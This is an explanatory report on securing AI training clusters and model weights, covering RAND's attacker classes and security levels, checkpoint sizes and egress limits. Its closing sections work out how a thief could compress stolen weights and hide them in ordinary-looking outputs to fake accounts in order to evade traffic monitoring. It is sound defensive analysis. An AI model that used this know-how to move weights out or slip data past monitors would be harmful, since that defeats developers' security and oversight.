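# The security of large AI training clusters, and how earlier generations of AI compute were protected

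## The parts of a training run and what can be taken from them

A training cluster is a large group of computers that work together for weeks or months to produce one AI model. It consists of accelerators (chips built for AI calculation, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs), host computers that send them data, storage, and a fast network. Training produces a very long list of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, so security is mostly about keeping the weights secret. An attacker can also corrupt the training, stop it, or use the machines for something else.

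The high cost of training explains the interest in model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It also defines five classes of attacker and five matching levels of protection, which later proposals for standards build on.

### One run from start to finish

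Engineers begin a training run by collecting and filtering text, code and images and placing them on a file system that every machine in the cluster can read. For Llama 3, a model with 405 billion parameters (individual weights), Meta built a 240-petabyte store across 7,500 servers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Researchers, storage administrators and any job that mounts the file system can normally read and write to it. Anyone who can write to it before the run starts can change what the model learns.

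A scheduler decides which job runs on which machines. Meta uses its own, called MAST; the Chinese datacentre in *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) uses schedulers built on Slurm and Kubernetes, two widely used open-source programs. Large training jobs need all their machines at the same time. On the Korean cluster in Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which trained a 102-billion-parameter model, the scheduler allocates all 60 servers at once or makes the job wait, because a partial allocation would deadlock the machines. A scheduler can therefore start code on every machine in the cluster, and so can its administrators or an intruder with one of their accounts.

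The code arrives in containers, which are software packages that include everything a job needs. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open model trained on the Swiss public supercomputer Alps, used containers based on images that Nvidia distributes, and Lablup's cluster also started from an Nvidia image. So software suppliers can influence a run without ever logging in.

Host computers pass the data to the accelerators. In Meta's cluster each server has eight GPUs and two ordinary processors. An administrator with full rights on a host can usually read whatever passes through it, and a technician who replaces a failed part can touch the hardware without an account. If the developer rents the machines, the cloud operator also has access. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes the usual division for models in service, in which the developer controls a virtual machine and its software, while the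 operator owns the servers, the switches and the links between chips. Much the same division holds for rented training hardware, although the paper notes that training tends to take place on more uniform clusters under tighter control.

No single GPU can hold a large model, so each one works on a slice of the model and a share of the data. After each batch, the GPUs exchange gradients, which are the corrections to the weights computed from that batch, and all of them apply the combined result. This traffic runs over Nvidia's NVLink within a server and over InfiniBand or a fast form of Ethernet between servers. Meta's links between servers run at 400 gigabits per second each. Lablup's cluster has three physically separate networks for gradient exchange, storage and management. The operators separated them for performance, to keep the traffic from interfering, but the separation also gives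 a defender natural places to put barriers.

The job periodically writes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model with the extra state needed to resume training. Lablup counted 523 checkpoints in 55 days, with a median gap of about two and a quarter hours during the main phase. Checkpoints go to shared storage, where researchers load them to check the model's progress and automated recovery software loads them after a crash.

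When training ends, the weights go to people who test the model, to people who train it further for particular uses, and finally to the servers that run it for customers. Jain and colleagues argue that the weights become much more exposed at this last step, because a fixed copy sits for long periods in the memory of many accelerators, often on other companies' premises, whereas during training the parameters change constantly and stay in a few clusters. This contrast is fair for the live parameters in accelerator memory but less so for training as a whole, since every checkpoint is also a fixed copy, and a late one may be nearly as good as the finished model.

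### How large the copies are

The size of each copy depends on how many bytes it stores per parameter. At 16 bits, or two bytes, a model with one trillion parameters has 2 terabytes of weights. A checkpoint is several times larger because it also stores the state of the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps running averages for every parameter. *FastPersist* (Wang, Ruwase and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft project on faster checkpoints, counts two bytes per parameter for the weight and 12 for the optimizer. That makes a checkpoint of the trillion-parameter model roughly 14 terabytes.

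| State | Bytes per parameter | One trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone, at 16 bits | 2 | 2 TB |
| Checkpoint without a separate 16-bit copy | 12 | 12 TB |
| Checkpoint with typical optimizer state | 14 | 14 TB |
| Live state in accelerator memory | 16 | 16 TB |

The 12-byte variant comes from a checkpoint measured at the Allen Institute for AI. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) reports that it took up 1,863 GiB for a model with 166.7 billion parameters. For each parameter, the checkpoint holds a 32-bit weight and two 32-bit averages, at four bytes each, and the software rebuilds the 16-bit weights after loading. Lablup's figures also give about 12 bytes per parameter, with roughly 20 gigabytes from each of 60 servers adding up to 1.2 terabytes for 102 billion parameters. The live state is larger because it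 includes the gradients; *ZeRO* (2019), an early paper on saving memory in training, puts it at 16 bytes per parameter. None of these figures is a minimum, since *BitSnap* (2025) describes a method that shrinks the model part of a checkpoint 16-fold and the optimizer part by half.

A thief who only wants to run the model can discard the optimizer state and keep 2 of the 14 terabytes. The rest matters to someone who wants to continue the interrupted run, because training cannot restart properly without it, according to *DataStates-LLM* (2026). The holder of a checkpoint doesn't need the original machines, either. For convenience, Tao and colleagues label each saved piece by its place in the whole model so that a run can resume on a different arrangement of GPUs, which would also help a thief.

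A complete copy is easiest to find in the checkpoint store, which holds everything in one place, already labelled. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 16 terabytes of live state would be spread across at least 200 of them, and someone who read the memory of one GPU would get at most half a percent of it.

### Why a run needs many copies and many hands

Hardware fails often at this scale. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of the Llama 3 run, 419 of them unexpected. Because the GPUs work in step, one failed chip can force the whole job to restart. Failures are more frequent in larger clusters, and Lablup quotes an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have one about every half hour. Without a recent checkpoint, each failure would erase hours of work by thousands of machines.

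A training run therefore produces many copies of the model. Storage use on Lablup's cluster grew by about 510 terabytes in 55 days, mainly from checkpoints, which is enough for some 400 complete copies of the model at 1.2 terabytes each. Four hundred copies at 14 terabytes each would take 5.6 petabytes, a small part of Meta's store. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that fetching checkpoints from remote storage after a failure was too slow. ByteDance's system instead saves each machine's slice of the checkpoint in that machine's main memory and on its disk, with a backup on a second machine, as often as every training step. The live weights are also duplicated. In one configuration of the Llama 3 run, each group of 128 GPUs worked on one copy of the model, and 128 such groups ran in parallel.

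People need access for a different reason, which is that engineers often change a long run while it is under way. Over three months, Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 deliberate restarts that engineers made on ByteDance's platform to change code or data, 17.3% of all the incidents they logged. One job on 1,000 GPUs stopped and restarted often enough to make 28 separate runs in ten days. With each change, someone puts new code on every machine in the job.

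Faults can also cross the boundaries between companies. Five organisations operated Lablup's cluster: a telecoms company, the model developer, Lablup, Nvidia and a storage vendor. When the job grew to 60 servers, start-up took more than eight hours, and no team could find the cause in its own logs. The teams then put their measurements on one timeline, traced the delay to the way the job read its files, and cut it to under eight minutes. A strict rule that each party sees only its own layer would have made this diagnosis much harder.

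Security practice is to do the reverse and limit the number of copies, people and changes. Automation eases part of this conflict by moving access from people to software. Meta needed significant manual intervention only three times in those 54 days. ByteDance's controller can stop a job, expel machines from it and roll back its code, and it has a background program inside every part of the job. An attacker who took over that controller would have more reach than most employees. However, the system records every code change in a database, so an investigator can reconstruct who altered what, which would not be possible with informally shared administrator accounts.

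### Assets and harms

An attacker might want the weights, the checkpoints, the algorithms and code, the training data, or the computing capacity. RAND studies only the weights, for two reasons. The weights combine everything expensive about a model (the compute, the data, and the improvements in method), and a thief who has them needs only to know the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, and have enough hardware to run it. RAND adds that a thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

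The other reason is that weights are easier to protect. They are bulky, and most staff who use them don't need to read the whole file, so a company can put a restrictive interface in front of it. An architecture is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer", and many researchers have to know it. Training data often come from public sources or commercial sellers. Code and methods are still important. A rival with a large cluster might well prefer a better training method, which would improve every later model, to the weights of one model that will soon be out of date.

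These assets can be harmed in four ways. Only loss of secrecy is irreversible, and the owner may not notice it because copying leaves the original in place. Tampering means changing the data, code or weights in a way that alters how the model behaves. Loss of availability means that the run stops or slows down. Unauthorized use means that someone takes nothing but runs their own work on the cluster, or runs the model without permission. RAND leaves tampering and availability outside its scope, so a high RAND security level indicates resistance to theft but is weak evidence of resistance to sabotage.

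The best evidence about tampering in the engineering literature comes from accidents. Some faulty chips return wrong results without any error message, and Wan and colleagues at ByteDance warn that one corrupted gradient from one machine can contaminate the update on every other machine. In one case they needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the machines responsible. A deliberate change would presumably be harder to find if the attacker kept the usual measurements normal, but the engineers were looking for broken hardware and did not test that.

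### Stealing weights and imitating a model

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without entering the cluster. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling the company's Claude models without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The figures come from Anthropic, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) attributes the accusation to the company.

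*A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (2026) describes the imitator's goal as reproducing a large part of the model's useful performance, without needing an exact copy, and treats direct theft of weights as a separate problem. The imitator still has to train a model and pay for the computing. A thief who takes the weights has the original model, including any abilities the developer had blocked at the interface, and can run it where the developer can't see how it is used.

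Distillation and the theft of a checkpoint require different defences. Someone distilling a model must send every query through the developer's own servers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) characterises such an attacker by the number of queries they can make, the number of distinct prompts they have, and what the interface returns. A developer has some influence over at least the first and last of these. Controlling them does not hinder someone who copies a checkpoint from storage, and even a perfectly secured cluster does not prevent distillation.

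Queries alone can sometimes reveal a model's weights or other internals. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, cites work that recovered the nearly exact weights of a simple type of network from a few thousand queries, and other work that recovered some of a model's internals from limited interface output, such as word probabilities. These results fall far short of recovering a trillion parameters, and the practical way to get a frontier model's full weights is still to take them from the machines that store them.

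### The compute generations

Protections have changed with the hardware, so it helps to group clusters by their main accelerator family. The dates below are when each chip was introduced; large clusters usually followed a year or so later.

| Generation | Introduced | Example of a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | Summit, Oak Ridge National Laboratory: 27,648 GPUs |
| A100 | 2020 | Meta's RSC-1 and RSC-2: about 24,000 GPUs together |
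| H100 | 2022 | Meta's Llama 3 cluster: about 24,000 GPUs, up to 16,384 in the run |
| Blackwell | 2024 | Lablup's B200 cluster: 504 GPUs |
| Vera Rubin | 2026 | Too new for a typical figure |

Over the same period, Google introduced its TPU v3 in 2018, the v4 in 2021, the v5p in 2023 and Ironwood in 2025. The Summit figure follows from *RedPajama* (2024), which gives 4,608 servers with six V100s each. Many scientific projects shared Summit, and language-model training used only part of it. The Blackwell example is small because it comes from a mid-sized run whose operators published their logs. It is not evidence that clusters shrank, since Wan and colleagues mention one of 100,000 GPUs at Elon Musk's company xAI in 2025.

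## Expert analyses of attackers and attack routes

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* is the source of most of the vocabulary that developers and policymakers now use for threats to AI models. It defines five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (OC for operational capacity), and five levels of protection, SL1 to SL5 (SL for security level). Both scales rest mainly on expert judgement because very few thefts of model weights have become public.

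### How RAND made its estimates

The report is based on interviews with 32 experts (31 according to its conclusion), along with academic papers, government documents, commercial security reports and press coverage. Fourteen of the experts worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. Six were national security officials and six came from the information security industry. The rest were four independent AI experts who had previously worked at frontier developers and two specialists on insiders, people who misuse their legitimate access.

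They used this material to compile a list of attack vectors, the separate methods that can bring a thief closer to the weights. They normally included a method if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world. They also included some AI-specific methods that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and a few advanced state methods that several experts vouched for without public evidence.

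The experts then estimated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. RAND showed them provisional scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops where they could argue face to face. RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong, and most commented on only a minority of the methods. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so each published score is a rounded "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average.

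### The five classes of attacker

RAND defines each class by what a single operation has at its disposal.

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
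| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure; an insider has far fewer resources but legitimate access |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with varied skills, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

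The labels in the second column are only examples. An operation's class depends on its resources, so one government can appear in two rows. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. The threat to a developer therefore depends on how much a government wants its model.

OC3 is the least uniform class. It includes both a ten-person criminal group and a single disgruntled researcher who may have no budget or hacking skills. RAND puts them together because defending against either costs about the same, although the necessary measures only partly overlap.

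The budgets cover the operation but not the tools an attacker already owns. At OC4, $10 million for 100 people over a year comes to $100,000 each, which would pay for little beyond salaries. RAND notes that once states have developed a way of breaking into a common program, using it again costs them little. The budgets are also small compared with the value of the weights. In 80,000 Hours' interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the report's lead author, estimates that stealing the weights saves a thief at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably much more once talent and infrastructure are included.

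### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

Fifteen of RAND's 38 attack methods are ordinary computer intrusion, in four categories: running unauthorized code, misusing credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing that system. A fifth category has five methods specific to AI, such as tampering with machine-learning software before the developer installs it. Of the remaining 18 methods, three involve reaching isolated networks or picking up leaked signals, seven involve physical access, three go through suppliers, and five are human intelligence, which includes bribery and planting a job candidate. A security team that thinks only about hacking would miss nearly half the list. Physical methods can be inexpensive. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

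Each method has a score from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, and each additional point raises the range by 20 percentage points. Three examples, converted into percentages, show how differently the chances rise.

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an extra, less secure copy of sensitive data | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
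| Bribing or otherwise winning over an employee | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting digital access to an air-gapped network | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |

The first row is especially relevant to training clusters because a long run can leave hundreds of checkpoints in storage. Even an amateur has some chance of finding a badly protected copy, and RAND's experts expected a standard state operation to succeed more than 80% of the time. Bribery becomes likely at OC3, the first class with a large budget. An air gap, meaning no network connection to the outside, is a serious obstacle to standard state operations but not to OC5 attackers.

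Across the whole table, no methods have a better than 60% chance of success for OC1, compared with two for OC2, 13 for OC3, 18 for OC4 and 29 for OC5. Nine methods score 1 for the first three classes and higher for states, although RAND gives the number as eight in its text. They include planted job candidates, armed break-ins and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals a machine gives off, such as radio emissions. A company that has only worried about criminals may never have considered these methods.

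In these percentages, "success" means completing one step that brings the attacker closer to the weights, and a theft usually takes several. The experts assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only SL1 protection. If a method consists of defeating a particular defence, such as an air gap, they assumed that the defence was in place. Each score is for the most capable attacker in the class.

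Each score refers to one attempt. If a method works 20% of the time, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of at least one success. Real attempts on the same target are not independent, because a weakness that was absent the first time is often still absent the tenth, and because defenders learn. Even so, a low score is only modestly reassuring when an attacker can keep trying.

### The five security levels

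A system at a given security level can resist the attacker class of the same number. RAND sets a benchmark for each level, listing the measures that its experts considered the minimum. Each benchmark includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Definition | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Can likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1) | Multifactor login, access logs, minimum necessary permissions, regular software updates |
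| SL2 | Can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts, meaning moderate-effort or untargeted attacks (OC2) | Weights only on servers, encryption keys in a dedicated system, monitoring of all copies, mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3) | Central storage, a restricted software interface to the weights, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, two independent security layers |
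| SL4 | Can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | Isolated storage, hardware limits on the rate of output, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Could plausibly be claimed to stop most of the top-priority operations that the most capable states run (OC5) | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equivalent to that for Top Secret information, eight independent layers |

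Even a system that actually reached SL5 would not be immune to attack. These definitions change from "likely" to "could plausibly be claimed" at SL5, and the word "most" at three of the levels allows for some successful attacks.

SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 addresses this risk by reducing the number of people who can read the weights and requiring everyone else to use an interface that makes copying difficult. Some experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number with read access falls to something like the low tens, while others thought such a large reduction was unnecessary or unworkable.

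At SL4, RAND calls for specialised hardware to enforce security rules at the most critical points, instead of relying on ordinary software and general-purpose hardware. This includes confidential computing, which protects data in use even from the machine's own operator. In mid-2024, RAND still considered the technology too immature for production use.

RAND started from the scores when assigning security measures to levels. A defence against a given attack method belongs in the lowest level whose attacker class scores above 1 on that method. For example, side-channel attacks score 1 for OC3 and 2 for OC4, so defences against them begin at SL4. A system can therefore meet the SL3 benchmark without any specific defence against a method that gives an OC3 attacker up to a one-in-five chance of success.

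A level is defined by which attackers would fail, and the benchmark is a rough guide to reaching it. RAND says the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company could carry out every SL3 measure on its main weight store and still fall short of SL3 because an old checkpoint sits on a forgotten test server. Another company could reach SL3 through different measures. A company could also drop a level without changing anything if attackers of that class became more capable.

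A claim to have reached a security level (SL) must also specify which systems it covers. RAND treats training, research, internal use, the public service and installations on customers' premises as separate environments, so "we are at SL3" is informative only if it covers every place where the weights exist. Auditors also need concrete requirements to check. RAND has since written 262 controls for SL3, and there is a draft standard for SL5.

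### Protecting methods as well as weights

RAND's 2024 report left out training methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which RAND published in July 2026, applies the 2024 report's framework to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stolen weights give a thief a working model straight away, but a stolen method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to train one.

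Such knowledge is harder to contain than a file, partly because it can be much smaller. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, whereas a few lines of code, a whiteboard diagram or a short conversation can convey a valuable method. Limiting the data that leaves a network does not stop someone from describing a method over the phone. The knowledge is also harder to contain because it is spread across source code, design documents, chat messages, slides and the memories of everyone who worked on it. The SL2 rule that weights may exist only on servers eliminates a class of attacks on laptops, but no similar rule can apply to what a researcher remembers.

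Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories, six of them new. Four of the new ones exploit the fact that people can see, hear or repeat an idea: surveillance from outside a building, hidden devices inside it, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and elicitation (drawing out secrets in a seemingly innocent conversation). The fifth is the risk from former employees. In the sixth, an attacker poisons training data so that a model later leaks the developer's secrets. They count the other 38 as carried over from 2024 but have evidently regrouped them, because seduction now has its own entry, while password guessing and model distillation no longer do.

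Five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the five attacker classes. They depend above all on compartmentalization, which means dividing knowledge so that no single person or account can give away all of it. In the paper's example, an invented company has a secret recipe for cheaper training, and a researcher who chooses training data needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

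At ISL1, an employee outside the recipe team can read all of the team's files, as any employee can. At ISL2, her manager asks the team for the information, and the team sends a summary. At ISL3, a member of the team writes a version with the actual techniques removed and sends it through a channel that logs transfers and flags unusual ones. At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys. At ISL5, people in the most sensitive compartments may work in only one of them, may not work on the secrets remotely, and might have to live on site.

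Strong security measures restrict the free exchange of ideas, which is presumably one source of good methods. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that such measures work and are expensive, but disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets justify the expense. A company can also choose different security levels for different assets, such as level 4 for weights and ISL2 for methods.

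The evidence behind this second report is thinner. It comes from 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten who took part separately, plus follow-up interviews and a literature search. The experts considered human intelligence the most serious threat, and they judged several methods feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords and exploiting badly configured systems. The report's list of tables includes no table of scores, so outsiders can't examine these judgements method by method, as they can those from 2024.

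### How much the scores can support

The 2024 experts largely agreed about ordinary computer intrusion and about the three weaker classes of attacker. They disagreed more about physical access, suppliers and human intelligence, and about OC4 and OC5. They disagreed most about side-channel attacks and access to large stocks of zero-days (software flaws unknown to those who could fix them). They mostly agreed that the answers for AI-specific methods were unknown. The scores are therefore least reliable for state attackers, who are the main reason for building anything above SL3.

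Public incidents can't correct the experts' estimates, because the best operations stay hidden. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Zero-days can also stay secret for years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an earlier RAND study in which an average of 6.9 years passed after an exploit developer discovered a flaw before someone else publicly disclosed it. An estimate based only on detected attacks would therefore be too low.

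RAND reasonably concludes that its scores may understate the threat, but its procedure could also overstate it. RAND discarded expert opinions that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that a certain class of attacker could not carry out an attack that members of that class had carried out. This mostly removes claims that an attack is impossible, because the public record consists of successful attacks and can hardly ever disprove a claim that an attack is easy. Outsiders also cannot test what officials say about secret operations. The 2026 report is not an independent check, since Sella Nevo and Henry Alexander Bradley worked on both reports.

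The scores also predate AI systems that can find and exploit software flaws. RAND marked seven methods as liable to change very rapidly, including social engineering (deceiving people into giving access) and password guessing, but finding zero-days was not among them. The experts gave an amateur at most a 20% chance of finding and using a zero-day, a lone professional 20–40%, and an OC3 group 60–80%. By 2026, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues were warning in *AI Security Priorities* that AI's growing capabilities help attackers identify vulnerabilities and launch or expand attacks.

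This affects the framework because its attacker classes are defined by people and money, which are both proxies for skilled labour. If software supplies some of that labour, one person with $10,000 may be able to do what used to take a team. The benchmarks would then have to change too. Access to zero-days at scale scores 1 for OC2 and 2 for OC3, so raising OC2's score by one point would, under RAND's rule, move the corresponding defences from SL3 to SL2. Bribery and planted employees should be less affected. Defenders can use the same tools, and the experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked research on AI that writes more secure code among their ten most important priorities.

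### The dispute over state-proof security

The experts disagreed most fundamentally about defending against the most capable attackers (OC5). Some told RAND that the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others said that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

The sceptical argument starts with weights in daily use, which have to be kept on machines that answer requests from outside. Those machines also need updates, spare parts and staff, all of which are possible ways in. An OC5 attacker has years to study them, knows flaws that the public doesn't, and can turn to a supplier or an employee if attacking the software fails. The defender has to block every route because the attacker needs only one. RAND's list of severe breaches includes organisations with long experience of keeping secrets, among them several American intelligence agencies and the Iranian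 nuclear programme.

RAND describes SL5 as currently impossible to achieve, and it does not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard practice can defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

The score table is inconclusive. It gives OC5 a better than 80% chance of success with 20 of the 38 methods, but most of those scores are for attacks on a company with SL1 protection, and a frontier developer should be a much harder target. The air-gap score of 60–80% is more informative because it applies to a target that has the defence. Even so, a thief who gets into an isolated network must still get terabytes of data out.

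The usual reply to the sceptics is that a defence can be worth having even if the strongest attacker would eventually beat it. RAND's figures partly support this. If a leading state can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of top-priority OC5 operations, a system that defeats most OC4 operations forces that state to use one of its few OC5 operations or choose another target. Delaying a theft also helps, because a model stolen two years late may be well behind the frontier.

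The reply's argument about cost is weaker than it looks. A state that already owns suitable exploits can reuse them at little expense, so a defence adds a real burden only when it forces the attacker to develop something new or risk exposing a tool it needs for other targets. Isolation and specialised hardware probably do this better than another commercial security product. On balance, the reply is a good argument for SL3 and SL4, but it doesn't refute the sceptics about OC5. If a government made a model one of its few top priorities, SL4 would mainly delay that government.

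Another response is to change what "daily use" involves. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities that run trained models, with strict partitions, one-way data links, and mathematically verified protocols between the parts. The drawbacks include limited connectivity and fixed software. Training would be harder to fit into such a building because engineers often change code and data during a run.

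Some of the protection may have to come from outside the data centre. Gekker and colleagues asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank priorities for AI security. The leaders ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first in importance, confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Gekker and colleagues argue that threats from states are more than any single company can handle. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells security assessments, and they disclose that several of the recommendations could expand its market. One of the three, Dan Lahav, also co-wrote the 2024 report.

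RAND's experts also disagreed about limiting how much data can leave the systems that have access to the weights. Some considered such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Calculations can help more than opinions here, because much of the answer depends on the size of the weights and the speed of the outgoing connections.

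## Calculating how fast weights can be copied out

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a network in a given time. It makes the large size of the weights an advantage for the defender. A thief can copy out a password or a customer list in a fraction of a second, but needs a fast connection or a lot of time to copy out terabytes of weights. Anthropic announced preliminary limits of this kind in 2025.

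The cap on outgoing data limits theft even if nobody notices the thief. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker can't have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, 2026). Monitoring, however, fails against an intruder who can make their activity look normal. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which is meant to protect against state attackers, therefore relies on a physical cap as its last barrier.

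### The basic arithmetic

The time a theft takes follows from three quantities:

time = (size of weights ÷ compression ratio) ÷ bandwidth available to the attacker

The table gives the time to copy the 2 terabytes of a trillion-parameter model at several speeds, with and without compression.

| Bandwidth available to the attacker | Uncompressed | Compressed 4-fold | Compressed 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
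| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 100 megabytes per second | 5.6 hours | 1.4 hours | 21 minutes |
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 6 days | 1.4 days |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 6.3 years | 1.6 years | 145 days |

A defender can also solve the formula for the cap. For the theft to take a year when the thief compresses the weights 16-fold, the cap would have to be about 4 kilobytes per second, slower than an old dial-up modem.

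The calculation should use the bandwidth of the whole site. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and sends a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. A limit on each server would hardly slow this down, so the limit has to apply where the data centre connects to the outside world.

A theft that takes days or weeks gives security staff a chance to find it and cut the connection. If it takes years, the model may be obsolete by the time the thief has all of it. During training, the thief also has to copy the whole of one saved checkpoint, because pieces of the live weights taken on different days would come from different versions of the model.

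### How far a thief can compress the weights

The compression ratio is the hardest of the three quantities to know in advance. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tried to measure it in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. Companies usually compress models two- to fourfold to make them cheaper to run, but the compressed model has to answer queries quickly and well without being unpacked or retrained. A thief can accept a copy damaged by heavier compression, unpack it once on other machines, and train it further until most of its abilities return. This costs far more than a company would want to pay each time it used a model, but far less than training a new one.

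The main experiments used two small open models from Alibaba, Qwen2-1.5B (1.5 billion parameters) and Qwen2-7B (7 billion). The scores below are from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. Guessing earns about 25%.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Compression | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
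| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost 1.6 points when compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter, which Brown and colleagues describe as 16-fold compression. When compressed to that size with a leading method designed for everyday use, it scored no better than guessing. The repair took one billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of further training, about 0.01% of the original seven trillion. Random weights given the same repair also scored no better than guessing, so the knowledge must have come from the stolen copy.

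The exam score somewhat understates the damage from compression. On a test of how well the model predicts ordinary web text, its error rose from 3.28 to 3.69 at 1.15 bits, which makes it about 50% more uncertain about each token. The larger model did much worse, scoring lower at 11-fold compression than the uncompressed small model, but it had only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of what the smaller model received. A thief with a large cluster could do more repair training, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the lost performance that would recover.

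The paper's claim of 100-fold compression has weaker support. It is based on Llama-3-70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, whose weights changed very little when the researchers compressed them 160-fold. They lacked the resources to test how well the compressed model worked. They also found signs that larger models compress better, which would make frontier models faster to copy out, but this too is based mostly on comparing numbers in the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes about one bit per parameter as likely to be feasible, but it relies on preliminary work from the same project, so it isn't independent confirmation.

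For planning, 16-fold is a sensible assumption, but a cautious defender should allow for the possibility of 100-fold. A thief could also train a smaller imitation of the model inside the cluster and steal that, but this would occupy many accelerators for a long time, which is hard to hide.

### From compression to the odds of success

Brown and colleagues include compression in a model of a complete theft. They assume that the attacker has already broken into the servers that answer customers' queries, and that the company inspects all outgoing traffic. The attacker therefore hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers to fake customer accounts. The number of days needed, *T*, is the compressed size of the weights divided by the product of the data each account receives per day, the number of accounts, and the share of that data that can carry hidden content. The chance of success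 is (1 − *p*)^*T*, where *p* is the chance of detection on any one day.

They assume a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, up to 200,000 fake accounts among 100 million daily users, and a hidden share of up to 10%. With the highest values, the formula gives these times:

| What the average user receives each day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
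| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4.4 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

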